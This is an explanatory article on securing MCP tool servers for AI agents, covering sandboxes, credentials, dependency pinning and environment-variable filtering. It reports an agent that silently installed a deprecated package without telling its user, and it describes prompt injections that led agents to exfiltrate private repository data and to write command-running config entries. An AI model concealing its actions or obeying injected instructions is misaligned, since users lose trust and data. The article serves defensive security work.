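# Running third-party tool servers for AI agents: sandboxes, credentials, proxies and environment variables

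## How an agent starts a tool server, and what can go wrong

A tool server is a program that offers an AI agent callable tools, such as searching an issue tracker, reading a folder or querying a database. The agent is a language model inside an application that carries the model's requests to other programs and returns the results. These exchanges usually use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In July 2026 the project behind it reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so that figure doesn't show the number of users, but tool servers are clearly common software now.

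Anyone can publish a tool server, and a user often installs one by pasting a few lines into a settings file. The program named in those lines then runs on the user's machine or inside an evaluation worker, which is a process or container that runs an agent on test tasks.

A process is a running program. When one process starts another, the new one is its child process and inherits several things from the parent, including a user identity and a set of environment variables. An environment variable is a named text value that a process holds and can pass to its children, such as HOME, which gives the location of the user's home directory. A credential is a secret that a service accepts as proof of who is asking, such as a password, an API key or an access token, and usually anyone with a copy can use it. A proxy is a process that relays network connections for other programs and can allow, refuse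 or alter them. A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by an operating system or a virtual machine, on what a process can read, write and connect to.

The client is the agent application that starts or connects to tool servers. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, follows the protocol's own documents and divides this application into a host and the client components inside it, one for each server. The host and its components normally run under one user account, so they can be treated as one when considering access.

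### From a configuration entry to the first tool call

The Model Context Protocol project's guide to local servers includes an entry for a server that queries the Brave search engine. Shortened, it looks like this:

```json
"brave-search": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-brave-search"],
  "env": { "BRAVE_API_KEY": "..." }
}
```

The `command` field names the program to run, `args` lists its arguments, and `env` sets environment variables for the server, in this case an API key. A server that the client starts this way is called a stdio server because it sends and receives messages over the standard input and output streams.

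1. The client reads the entry. Claude Desktop, the application in the guide, does so whenever it starts.
2. The client asks the operating system to run the command as a child process and gives it an environment. Clients differ in how many of their own variables they pass along with the ones in the entry.
3. The command runs. Here `npx`, a launcher for JavaScript packages, fetches the named package if the machine lacks it and executes it; the `-y` answers the launcher's "install this?" question in advance.
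4. The client asks the server for its tools. It writes one line of JSON, a text format for structured data, to the server's standard input, and the server answers with a line on its standard output: the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language, and the arguments the tool takes.
5. The client places those descriptions in front of the model, next to the user's request.
6. The model picks a tool and produces arguments for it. The client may ask the user to approve the call, and then writes it to the server as another line.
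7. The server does the work, typically by calling a web service with the API key from its environment, and writes back a result for the model to read.

The line in step 6 is short. With the accompanying metadata left out, a call looks like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"search","arguments":{"query":"opening hours"}}}
```

The third-party server's code is already running by step 3, before the model has seen any tools. According to the MCP project's guide, Claude will ask for the user's approval before every file operation. That approval comes at step 6 and covers only what the model asks the server to do, so the server can still act on its own without approval.

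Clients also launch the same server repeatedly. The Model Context Protocol project advises clients to restart a stdio server that exits unexpectedly, and many clients start their servers again with each session. On a workstation in the lab of Corelight, a network-security firm, a coding assistant started a single server 162 times in one week, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026).

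Descriptions of MCP from before July 2026 include an extra step, the `initialize` exchange, in which client and server agreed on a protocol version and exchanged details of their capabilities. The version of 28 July 2026 removed this step, and each request now carries that information. A client that still supports older servers first sends a `server/discover` query, then falls back to the `initialize` exchange unless it gets a reply that a current server would give. Steps 1 to 3 are unchanged.

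### Why the server has its user's rights

Operating systems attach most permissions to user accounts and few to individual programs. By default, a child process runs under its parent's account, so a server that a developer's client starts can open the developer's files, including private keys and saved logins, and can connect to any machine that the developer's computer can reach. According to the MCP project's guide, the server can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand.

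The file server in the guide's main example takes a list of permitted directories as arguments. The server's own code enforces this list, not the operating system. *Connect to local MCP servers*, an unofficial guide on modelcontextprotocol.info, calls such a list "an implementation agreement, not an operating-system sandbox". A well-written server stays within the listed directories, but a hostile server, or one that an attacker has taken over, can open others.

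What a tool server can reach depends on the account it runs under. Corelight's workstation belonged to an administrator, and according to Help Net Security, the tool servers on it contacted the firewall and ten other management systems over 1,600 times in one week.

### Servers at a distance

A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client sends it each message as an HTTP request. The client doesn't start a child process, so the operator doesn't get the user's environment variables or access to the user's files. When a user adds a remote server to Claude by its address, Anthropic connects to it from its own infrastructure, and the user's computer doesn't contact the server.

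Remote and stdio servers also receive credentials differently. If a remote server requires authorization, the client attaches an access token to every request, and the server must reject tokens meant for other services. The Model Context Protocol project tells developers of stdio servers to "retrieve credentials from the environment" instead. According to Stack Overflow (2026), the client and local server do not authenticate each other, and the server uses the API key in the environment to log in to the service behind it. The key is therefore available as readable text inside a process that runs third-party code.

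Running a tool server remotely gives only limited protection. The server still receives whatever the model puts into a tool call's arguments, which can include private text the model read through another tool. Shen and colleagues also cite a 2025 flaw in `mcp-remote`, a client package, that let a malicious server run commands on the client's machine and by their account affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. The package did not properly check the login address that the server supplied. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance now requires clients to accept only ordinary web addresses for login, and forbids opening them through a shell, a program that interprets text as commands.

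### Five sources of harm

According to the same guidance, an attacker can compromise a local server by putting a harmful command into the client's configuration, hiding a harmful payload in the server itself, or using a web page in the victim's browser to reach an insecure server still listening on the machine. The Model Context Protocol project lists consequences including the execution of any command with the client's privileges and irrecoverable data loss, which it attributes to bugs in legitimate servers as well as to attackers. A client that offers one-click installation *must* get the user's consent to the launch command, but clients only *should* run the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges. A client can therefore meet every requirement in the guidance and still start each server with the user's full rights.

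Shen and colleagues cover a wider range, listing 38 threats, each backed by a documented attack or demonstration. They sort the threats by the type of countermeasure each needs. That suits an engineer choosing countermeasures, but it puts a hijacked software dependency and a coding mistake in an honest server into the same category. They also started from what an adversary could control, so they mostly leave out accidents. Asking where the fault lies is more useful for deciding what a process should receive. The server may be malicious, one of its dependencies may be compromised, an honest server may contain a flaw, injected text may steer the agent, or the agent or its operator may make a mistake.

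*Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises a report that the security firm Apiiro released in late November 2026 on malicious servers posing as helpers for two cryptocurrency exchanges. In an isolated test on Windows, one server fetched an encrypted payload about 18 seconds after it started, before the agent had called any tool, so an approval prompt for tool calls could not have prevented it. When the user copied a cryptocurrency address, the malware replaced it with one of the attackers' own. The operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might plausibly run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, forked or posted on them, 1,222 looked like a batch of fakes, so the repositories' popularity was not evidence that they were safe. Apiiro published no count of victims. It traced about $49,900 into the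 attackers' addresses but did not equate that sum with the victims' losses.

An honest author can still deliver a server that contains hostile code, because most servers depend on dozens of packages by other people. On 24 March 2026 somebody uploaded a tampered release of litellm, a widely used library for calling language models, to the public registry of Python packages. A researcher at FutureSearch discovered it because an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed it as a dependency of a dependency. The malicious file ran whenever Python started in an environment that contained the package, even if the plugin never used the library. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*, the file stole SSH keys (which log a user in to other machines), cloud credentials and database passwords. Users rarely see a server's dependencies change. One server on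 Corelight's workstation ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks while its configuration stayed the same.

A tool server can leak secrets even when its operator is honest. Mittwald, a German web host, ran a remote MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their web hosting. The server had a flaw that exposed users' session tokens, and an attacker who discovered it went on to compromise 56 customer projects, according to the company's incident report as described in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026). A session token shows that its holder has already logged in, so the attacker did not need passwords. Anyone who exploits such a flaw can take the secrets the server exposes, including any it did not need to hold.

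A prompt injection can succeed even when every program works as its developers intended. The agent reads a file, web page or issue that contains instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell that text apart from its user's wishes. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which an assistant used one tool to read a malicious file in a public GitHub repository, and the file led it to use a second tool to send out data from private repositories. They point out that sandbox isolation did not stop this, because the agent itself performed the privileged actions. This risk overlaps with that of a malicious server, which can put instructions in its tool descriptions because the model reads them all.

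Models and operators can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) treats such mistakes as a separate class of safety failure. A model may invent a tool's parameters and so send sensitive data to a public log, or it may fall into a loop of repeated calls. The survey gives no rates for these failures, but one operator mistake has been measured. Hush Security, an identity-security company, examined about 82,000 MCP configuration files in public GitHub repositories and found a credential written out in full in 12% of the places where a credential belongs, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026). The researchers did not try to log in with any of the credentials, and owners may have revoked some, so the figure is a better measure of how often people write credentials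 into these files than of how many working credentials are exposed. Removing a secret from the current file can still leave it readable in an earlier version, as happened in 243 of the 7,681 configurations whose history Hush examined.

### The issue-tracker example

These causes call for different precautions, but in each case the damage is limited to what the process, or the agent acting through it, could read, change or spend. Security engineers call this limit the blast radius, and for a stdio server, much of it can come from the environment variables the process receives.

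Attackers look for credentials in environment variables. In October 2026, a tampered build of the Claude Code extension for code editors was available to Cursor users for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the build sent its operator the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys, tokens, passwords or cloud credentials. It did not send their values, but the head of the firm that found the extension said the names alone showed the operator which machines to go after first. A stdio tool server that receives its client's whole environment could compile the same list.

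Suppose, then, that an evaluation worker runs an agent on test tasks, and that its environment holds eight variables.

| Variable | What it holds | What someone with a copy could do or learn |
|---|---|---|
| PATH | The directories in which the system looks for commands | Learn where programs are installed |
| HOME | The location of the home directory | Learn where settings and saved logins are likely to be |
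| TRACKER_TOKEN | A token for the issue tracker | Read and edit issues |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | A token for code repositories | Read or change the repositories that the token covers |
| AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY | The secret half of a cloud access key | Act in the cloud account, once they also have the key's identifier |
| MODEL_API_KEY | A key for a language-model service | Run queries at the owner's expense |
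| HTTPS_PROXY | The address of the outbound proxy, with a user name and password inside it | Send traffic through the proxy as the worker |
| NO_PROXY | The hosts that programs should contact directly | Learn the names of internal machines |

Five of the eight environment variables contain a secret. Four have TOKEN or KEY in their names, but the fifth is HTTPS_PROXY, so someone searching by name could easily miss the password in it.

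For one group of tasks, the agent has to look up and update issues, so the worker starts a third-party issue-tracker server. A package launcher fetches the server from a public registry. The server communicates over stdio and runs under the worker's own account. Its tools use one secret, TRACKER_TOKEN, and contact only the tracker's host.

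## What the launch command runs

On the evaluation worker, the entry for the issue-tracker server might look like this, with an invented package name:

```json
"issue-tracker": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "tracker-server"]
}
```

The entry is stored in a settings file, but it runs a program. MCP's development kits start whatever the `command` field names, then try to communicate with it. If the program isn't a tool server, the client gets an error only after the program has run, according to *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a technical report by the security firm OX Security. An entry therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a script, including who can write it, what exactly the user approved, and which code the command fetches when it runs.

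### Who can write an entry

Entries can come from the user or from other people working on the same project. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, reads personal entries from `~/.claude.json` and shared ones from `.mcp.json` in the project folder. Anyone who can get a change into the project can therefore put a command on every other developer's machine.

Agents write entries as well. When a developer asks for "a GitHub MCP", the agent has to pick a package, and researchers at Glow Labs found sessions in which it picked an abandoned one. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that in 98% of those sessions the agent appears to have supplied the name from the model's training data. Glow Labs looked only at sessions that involved an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't show how often agents choose badly. In one session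 the agent looked the package up, saw the notice "This package is deprecated", and installed it without telling the user.

Some web services also let customers add tool servers, which the service then starts on its own machines, so a stranger may write the entry.

### The dispute over stdio configuration

In April 2026, OX Security called command execution through stdio configuration a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP. It had made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects and listed ten CVEs, the public identifiers for reported flaws, although one number appears twice in its table. Six of the ten flaws let an attacker submit a command through a product's user interface. Vendors had patched three of the ten by publication.

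OX also cited more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count measures how widely the development kit has spread, but many of those copies may be safe, because a copy is open to this attack only where an outsider's text can reach the command field.

Anthropic had already rejected the report. When OX contacted it on 7 January 2026, the company answered that running the command is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that the design "does represent a secure default", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* also quotes Anthropic as saying that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose adapter passes entries to the same code, told OX that application authors must check their own input. Anthropic later updated its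 security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters and left responsibility with developers.

OX replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not be expected to find the same problem on their own. It had asked Anthropic either to restrict the kits to a predefined list of commands or to add a flag that developers must set before the kits accept arbitrary commands.

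A user who puts a launch command in their own settings file could run the same command in a terminal, so the entry gives them no new power. Anthropic's argument holds in this case, and the Model Context Protocol project likewise calls the stdio transport "not inherently vulnerable".

Anthropic's argument doesn't apply to a web service that accepts entries from strangers. The person who writes an entry there doesn't own the machine that runs it, so the writer's permission doesn't protect the machine's owner. LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, accepted stdio entries without a login, and OX Security counted over 915 installations reachable from the internet. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote server types in its interface, but its servers didn't check that incoming requests used those types. OX was able to run commands on Letta's production machines. A service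 can close both gaps by refusing stdio entries from outside, or by letting customers choose only among complete entries written by the operator.

The entries need to be complete because a list of permitted commands isn't enough. Flowise, another agent-building tool, allowed only certain commands and stripped out special characters. OX got past the filter because one of the permitted launchers can run other commands when given certain arguments. This counts against OX's own proposal for a command list in the development kits, because the list would have to include `npx`, which starts a large share of tool servers and will fetch and run any published package.

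The flag is a better idea. A developer who had to set an option called `allow_unsafe_command_execution` would at least learn what the function does, though the flag wouldn't make any entry safe. OX ran commands on six live platforms, and when that many teams make the same mistake, the interface is probably part of the cause. Anthropic is right that a service must check what it accepts, but the interface should still include a warning that is easy to add.

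The attack OX reported on the code editor Windsurf falls between the two cases. The settings file belongs to the user, but the agent can write to it, and a prompt injection led the agent to add an entry that ran immediately. Anthropic's defence depends on the user being able to refuse the file change, but according to OX, Windsurf didn't show the user what would change. OX classed the attack as "zero-click", though by its own account the user first copies a prompt from the attacker's website. Protecting the settings file from such writes is a separate control.

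### What the user approved

The Model Context Protocol project requires clients that offer one-click installation to get the user's consent before running anything. The client must show the exact command with all its arguments, without truncation. It must identify the step as potentially dangerous because it executes code, wait for explicit approval, and let the user cancel. The client should also highlight risky patterns, such as commands that ask for administrator rights, and warn that the server will run with the client's privileges.

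These rules apply when a user connects a new server. The guidance contains no matching rule for an approved entry that changes later.

*Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), by Kev Breen of Immersive Labs, describes how reviewing a pull request can lead to remote code execution (RCE). A maintainer opens their own project in Claude Code and accepts the prompt to trust the folder. Months later, a contributor sends a pull request, a proposed change kept on a separate branch, and the maintainer switches the folder to that branch to review it. If the branch contains a new `.mcp.json`, the commands in it run as soon as Claude Code opens, because Claude Code has to start each local server to get its list of tools. In Breen's test, this happened before he typed a request and didn't require a signed-in account.

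Anthropic told Breen that this was "working as designed". In its view, trusting a folder covers the project's configuration and anything the user later checks out into the folder, including other branches. The company compared this to Workspace Trust in the editor VS Code, which also doesn't ask again after a branch switch. Breen accepts that the behaviour fits Anthropic's threat model, but thinks that threat model is wrong. He argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone opens against it, and that an agent can execute content that an editor would only display.

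*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security firm Mindgard, points out that VS Code asks users to confirm their trust in an MCP server again when its configuration changes. In February 2026, Mindgard reported that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI did not, and all three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. OpenAI's reviewer worried about approval fatigue, where people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. Mindgard answered that the configuration files rarely change once a project is set up, so an ordinary week would bring no prompts. That seems plausible for most projects, though Mindgard offers no measurements.

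Datadog Security Labs found that Codex asks the user to review the exact definition of a project's command hook, a command the agent runs when a particular event occurs. But it starts the project's local MCP servers once the user trusts the folder, without a similar review.

Anthropic did fix closely related behaviour in its GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code automatically on pull requests. The action checked out the contributor's branch, read `.mcp.json` from it and enabled every server listed there. Anyone who could open a pull request could run commands on the machine and take the workflow's secrets once a privileged user or an automatic trigger started the action. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) rates the flaw, CVE-2026-47751, 5.3 out of 10. Since version 1.0.74, the action has restored `.mcp.json` and the `.claude/` folder from the base branch (the one the pull request would change)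 before Claude Code starts, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*.

The action switches branches by itself, while on a workstation a person does so. But Breen's maintainer switches branches to read the change and hasn't approved it yet either. An automated run also has nobody to answer a trust dialog, and Adversa AI found that Claude Code skips the dialog entirely when it runs without a user interface. An evaluation worker also runs unattended, so it should take its server entries from a source that the code under test can't modify.

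What a changed file can do depends on what the client stored when the user approved the server. Belt found in *MCP Config Swap* that Claude Code versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63 recorded only the server's name, so a changed command under the same name started without a prompt. A server with an unknown name still triggered a prompt, but Breen saw none for the server that his branch introduced, possibly because of a change between releases or an earlier "yes to all" answer. Cursor had the same weakness (CVE-2025-54136), and its developers released a fix 13 days after disclosure, according to Mindgard.

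Belt's solution is to store a hash of the whole entry: the command, its arguments, its environment variables, and the server's address and type. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. The client recomputes the hash at each start and prompts the user again if it no longer matches the stored one. Mindgard would also hash any scripts the configuration refers to, and show the user what changed and who changed it.

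| Change since the approval | If the client stored the name | If the client stored a hash of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| New server name | Asks again | Asks again |
| Same name, different command or arguments | Starts the server | Asks again |
| Same entry, but the script it points to has changed | Starts the server | Starts the server, unless the hash covers the script |
| Same entry, but the package has a new release | Can run the new release | Can run the new release, if the entry names no version |
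| Same entry and version, but a dependency has changed | Can run the new dependency | Can run the new dependency |

A hash of the entry is clearly better than a name and takes little extra work. Breen concedes that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes, and that some users will click through the new prompts. Replacing an access token stored in the entry also changes the hash and causes a prompt, which is one more reason to keep secrets out of the entry. The cases in the last two rows of the table need a different control, because the code that the entry launches changes while the entry's text stays the same.

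### Which code the command fetches today

`npx` and its Python counterpart, `uvx`, are package runners. The issue-tracker entry names no version, so anyone who can publish `tracker-server` can change what the worker runs without editing its settings. That includes co-maintainers and anyone who has stolen a publishing token, as Archestra's *npx MCP server install is not installation* points out.

The first improvement is to pin the version by writing `tracker-server@1.2.3`, as Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* recommends. A new release then reaches the worker only when somebody edits the entry. But the pin covers only that package, which usually declares its own dependencies as ranges. A range such as `~1.2.3` accepts later patch releases, such as 1.2.4. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* reports that in a wave of attacks on npm, the public registry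 of JavaScript packages, attackers published malicious code as patch releases, which even a narrow range would have let in.

James Lagermann of Corelight measured this drift on his company's lab workstation. The entry for one community server specified an exact release, but 23 of the server's 69 packages changed versions over five weeks, which produced the 15 different sets of dependencies. The changed packages included the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP development kit itself. According to Help Net Security, the project supplied a lock file, but `uvx` skipped it and used the package's declared dependencies.

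A lock file lists the exact version of every package that a program needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies. If it also holds a hash of each package file, the installer rejects any file that differs from the original. Without the lock file, `uvx` chose versions again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Most launches reused a stored copy, but the workstation still held 19 builds of the same release, or about one every couple of days. Each rebuild can install a hijacked release like litellm's, even one that stays on the registry for only a few hours.

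Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, install or container image build. The sample wasn't random, and the detailed drift figures come from one server on one machine. But the drift results from how package runners normally work, so others who follow the same instructions will probably see similar drift.

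Corelight also tested a remedy on five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, which is an exact revision of the source code, and installed it once from a lock file with hashes. It turned off update checks and had the client launch the installed program directly, without a package runner. Over two weeks the client started these servers 457 times, and each server's package list always matched the list from installation day. For the issue tracker, a frozen entry could look like this:

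```json
"issue-tracker": {
  "command": "/opt/tool-servers/tracker/bin/tracker-server",
  "args": []
}
```

The worker's account should be able to read and execute that program but not change it. Frozen code can still be unsafe, because a lock file made on the day of an attack will pin the malicious package.

A frozen server also misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were security-sensitive. Similarly, the fix for CVE-2026-47751 automatically reached workflows that referred to Anthropic's action by a moving label such as `v1`, but users who had pinned a vulnerable version had to update by hand, according to OSV.

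Somebody therefore has to maintain the lock file. Lagermann checks his servers for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A less demanding option is a cooldown, which means accepting a new release only after it has been public for a week or two. According to a summary in tl;dr sec, William Woodruff argues for cooldowns because security vendors catch the vast majority of malicious dependencies within about a week. A cooldown would also delay urgent fixes, so it needs an exception for them. A frozen install, a nightly vulnerability check and a short wait before routine updates seem a reasonable default for an evaluation worker, where changing dependencies would also make test results harder to reproduce.

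Updating a server doesn't help if its maintainers have stopped work on it. Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in abandoned reference servers that agents were installing. Help Net Security reports that the maintainers archived the repository in May 2025 and told the researchers they would not fix the flaws there. The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. Vulnerability scanners may miss the flaws because they have no CVE numbers and a server started through `npx` doesn't appear in a project's dependency file. Glow's researcher suggests blocking such packages with the check that many agent applications can run before they execute a command.

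### Signed admission

Another approach is to let a server run only if a trusted party has vouched for it. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes an extension to MCP for this purpose. Alfredo Metere works for Enclawed, which already ships the mechanism in its own agent software, so this is a vendor's account of its product. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address. The document gives the server's identity, publisher and version, and its clearance, meaning how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before the first tool call, the client makes these checks:

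1. It fetches the document and confirms that it describes an MCP server and carries a signature.
2. It looks up the signer in its own list of trusted keys, and checks that the key hasn't expired and may vouch for the stated clearance.
3. It verifies the signature.
4. It confirms that the clearance is high enough for the task and, if the document lists permitted hosts, that the server's address is among them.

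A failed check blocks the server in the stricter edition of Enclawed's software but only produces a warning in the open edition. An admitted server can offer the model only the tools that the operator has listed in advance. In Metere's example, an agent may search a mailbox and create drafts, but the client refuses a call to `delete_everything` before it reaches the network. Metere tested the checks with evasive tool names and forged documents, many of them generated by a language model, and reports that the client rejected them all. This supports the claim that the checks work as specified, but the tests don't cover a malicious server that stays within its permitted tools, which Metere places outside the design's scope.

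The proposal is less useful for the problems in this section. The signed fields contain no hash of the server's code or dependencies. Corelight's server kept the same version number across all 15 sets of packages, so a single signed document could have remained valid for all of them. The client also fetches the document from the server's web address, which a stdio server doesn't have. A stdio server's code is also already running before the first tool call. Metere lists revoking individual documents as future work. Google's mail server publishes no such document, and Enclawed's client relies on a signed local registration for it instead.

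A local server's signature needs to cover the build. Docker ties each local server in its MCP registry to a specific Git commit, which fixes the server's own source code. According to Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026), Stacklok's open-source platform ToolHive runs servers in containers, and its registry component signs servers and verifies their provenance, the record of where a build came from. When a server comes without an image, ToolHive can build a container from a package manager, but the dependencies may then change from one build to the next.

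A valid signature shows who produced a build and that nobody has altered it since. An honest publisher can still sign a build that contains a hijacked dependency, so the signature's value depends on the review behind it. Review currently appears weak, since OX Security placed a malicious test entry in 9 of the 11 MCP registries it tried. An operator who runs only a few tool servers can get most of the benefit without a new standard by reviewing each server once, freezing it, and letting the worker start only those servers.

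## Which environment variables the server receives

The frozen entry specifies which program the evaluation worker runs as its issue-tracker server, and the client determines which of the worker's eight environment variables that program receives. When one process starts another, it gives the operating system a list of names and values, and the new process receives its own copy. The server can read everything in its copy, but changing the copy doesn't affect the client. Many programming libraries pass on the parent's whole environment unless the programmer supplies a different one, so a client usually passes on all its variables if its developers never considered which ones the server should get.

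With full inheritance, the client passes its whole environment to the server. A client with a denylist removes variables that look sensitive and passes the rest. A client with an allowlist passes only a few harmless variables and those the server needs.

An allowlist is the best default for third-party code because its mistakes are easier to notice. A server usually breaks if the allowlist omits a variable it needs, and somebody then adds the missing name. If a denylist omits a secret, the server receives it and works normally, so nobody has a reason to check the list.

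### The Python kit's allowlist

MCP's Python development kit uses an allowlist. Its `get_default_environment` function copies only a fixed list of variables from the client's environment, skipping any that are unset or whose value begins with "()". The function's source appears in Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, a reference page for the kit. On Linux and macOS the list is HOME, LOGNAME, PATH, SHELL, TERM and USER. The TypeScript kit uses the same six, based on the default behaviour of `sudo`, the Unix command for running a program as another user, according to a comment in its source reproduced in Glama's *Codebase MCP*. None of the six normally contains a secret. LOGNAME and USER hold the account name, SHELL names the user's preferred shell, and TERM describes the terminal.

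The "()" check guards against Shellshock, a flaw in Bash, a common Unix shell. Bash can store a function in an environment variable, whose value then begins with "()". Until 2014, Bash also ran any commands that followed the function's definition, so anyone who could set a variable could run commands in a Bash process that inherited it. Current versions of Bash don't have the flaw, but the check still helps on machines with old ones.

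The kit then combines the default environment with the `env` values from the server's entry:

```python
{**get_default_environment(), **server.env}
```

If both parts contain the same name, Python keeps the value from the second part. An entry can therefore add TRACKER_TOKEN or replace PATH, but leaving out HOME doesn't remove it. The kit doesn't apply the "()" check to values from the entry. Any `env` value adds to the default environment, but readers could think it replaces the defaults because the reference page describes them as what applies "if not specified".

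An allowlist can omit variables that a server needs. On Windows, the Python kit's allowlist originally left out PATHEXT, the list of file endings that Windows treats as programs, and a server without it can't find many executables. *Add PATHEXT to default STDIO env vars in windows* (timesler, 2025) fixed this by adding PATHEXT to the allowlist.

### Other kits and clients

According to a comment in the source code of OpenAI's Codex, MCP's documentation says that servers "inherit only a subset of environment variables automatically". That isn't true of every client, or even of every official kit.

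By default, the C# kit passes the server all of the parent process's environment variables. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class StdioClientTransportOptions*, values that the developer supplies overwrite the inherited ones, and a null value removes a variable. A developer can remove GITHUB_TOKEN this way but has to know that it is there. A later change to the kit's code adds an `InheritEnvironmentVariables` option. Setting it to false gives the server an empty environment, and a helper function supplies a short list of variables modelled on the lists in the Python and TypeScript kits. The option is true by default, so programs that don't set it still pass every variable.

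By default, Codex passes tool servers only the environment variables on a fixed allowlist, which OpenAI added in a code change titled *update McpClient::new_stdio_client() to accept an env*. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* describes two settings that let operators add more. Operators can specify names and values in `env`, or list only names in `env_vars` and have Codex copy the values from its own environment.

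Shell commands that the model proposes fall under a separate setting in Codex, `shell_environment_policy`. It began with a minimal default "to avoid leaking credentials", according to the change that introduced it, *introduce support for shell_environment_policy in config.toml*. OpenAI later changed the default to the full environment. The policy works in steps, which Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, sets out:

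1. Codex starts with all of its variables, a core set, or none.
2. If the automatic filter is on, Codex removes names that contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN.
3. It removes any names that match the user's exclusion patterns.
4. If the user has written an inclusion list, it keeps only the names on that list.
5. It adds the values that the user has set explicitly.

Steps 2 to 4 can only remove variables. If the automatic filter is on, putting GITHUB_TOKEN on the inclusion list won't restore it, so the user has to set it in step 5. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes the policy as covering "any subprocess" that Codex launches, so an operator could easily assume it also covers tool servers. Configuring the tool servers' variables separately is safer.

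An allowlist also has to be applied on the machine where the process runs. Codex can start commands on a remote computer, and it used to build their environment on the controlling computer and send it over. Remote processes could then inherit the controlling computer's HOME and PATH. A change by the developer jif-oai, *Build remote exec env from exec-server policy*, applies the policy on the remote computer instead. The same problem can easily occur in evaluation systems that send work from a central scheduler to many workers.

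Google's Gemini CLI uses a denylist. According to its manual, *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*, the client removes variables whose names contain TOKEN, SECRET, PASSWORD, KEY, AUTH or CREDENTIAL. It also removes Google's own API keys and anything that looks like a certificate or private key. Variables that the user lists in a server's entry are exempt, because Google treats the listing as informed consent to share them with that server.

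This protection has varied between versions. On 28 January 2026 Google merged *Fix unintended credential exposure to MCP Servers* (Adib234, 2026), which made the filter mandatory for stdio servers. Two weeks later the same developer undid the change in *Revert unintended credentials exposure* without giving a reason. Google's automated code reviewer flagged the reversal as a critical vulnerability and recommended against it, but the maintainers merged it within the hour and shipped it in version 0.28.2. The current manual describes the filter as on by default again. An operator who relies on a client's filter should therefore test the installed version, for example by running a harmless server that reports the names of the variables it receives.

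Google's automated reviewer had also given contradictory feedback on the original change. It first flagged that settings for extensions, which are add-ons that can bring their own tool servers, would bypass the filter. After a revision, it flagged that filtering those settings would break the extensions. Google's current rule resolves this sensibly by having the client filter only the variables a server would get by accident, not those somebody deliberately gave it.

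Claude Code removes credentials only if the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, it then removes Anthropic and cloud-provider credentials, login details in package-registry addresses, and any other variable it recognises as a credential. Claude Code checks values as well as names, so it can catch a secret with an unusual name. But Anthropic says it leaves GitHub tokens and proxy settings in place. Anthropic's GitHub Action turns this removal on automatically when its operator lets people without write access trigger the action.

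Clients also add their own variables. Claude Code gives each stdio server a session identifier, a marker showing that Claude Code started it, and the project's path, which Anthropic mentions in its guide to tool servers. These aren't secrets, but an operator will see them when comparing a server's environment with the worker's.

### The issue-tracker server under each rule

Full inheritance passes the issue-tracker server all eight of the worker's variables, including three service secrets it doesn't need: `GITHUB_TOKEN`, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` and `MODEL_API_KEY`. The table shows what would reach the server if its entry had no `env` field. The row for Claude Code with scrubbing is correct only if Claude Code recognises `TRACKER_TOKEN` and `MODEL_API_KEY` as credentials.

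| Client or kit | Worker variables that reach the server | Unneeded service secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Python and TypeScript kits | PATH, HOME | None |
| C# kit | All eight | Three |
| Codex | PATH, HOME | None |
| Gemini CLI | PATH, HOME, NO_PROXY, and HTTPS_PROXY unless the filter spots the password in it | None |
| Claude Code | All eight | Three |
| Claude Code with scrubbing | PATH, HOME, HTTPS_PROXY, NO_PROXY, GITHUB_TOKEN | One |

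With an allowlist, the operator then adds TRACKER_TOKEN, which brings the total to three variables. In Gemini CLI's format, the entry could look like this:

```json
"issue-tracker": {
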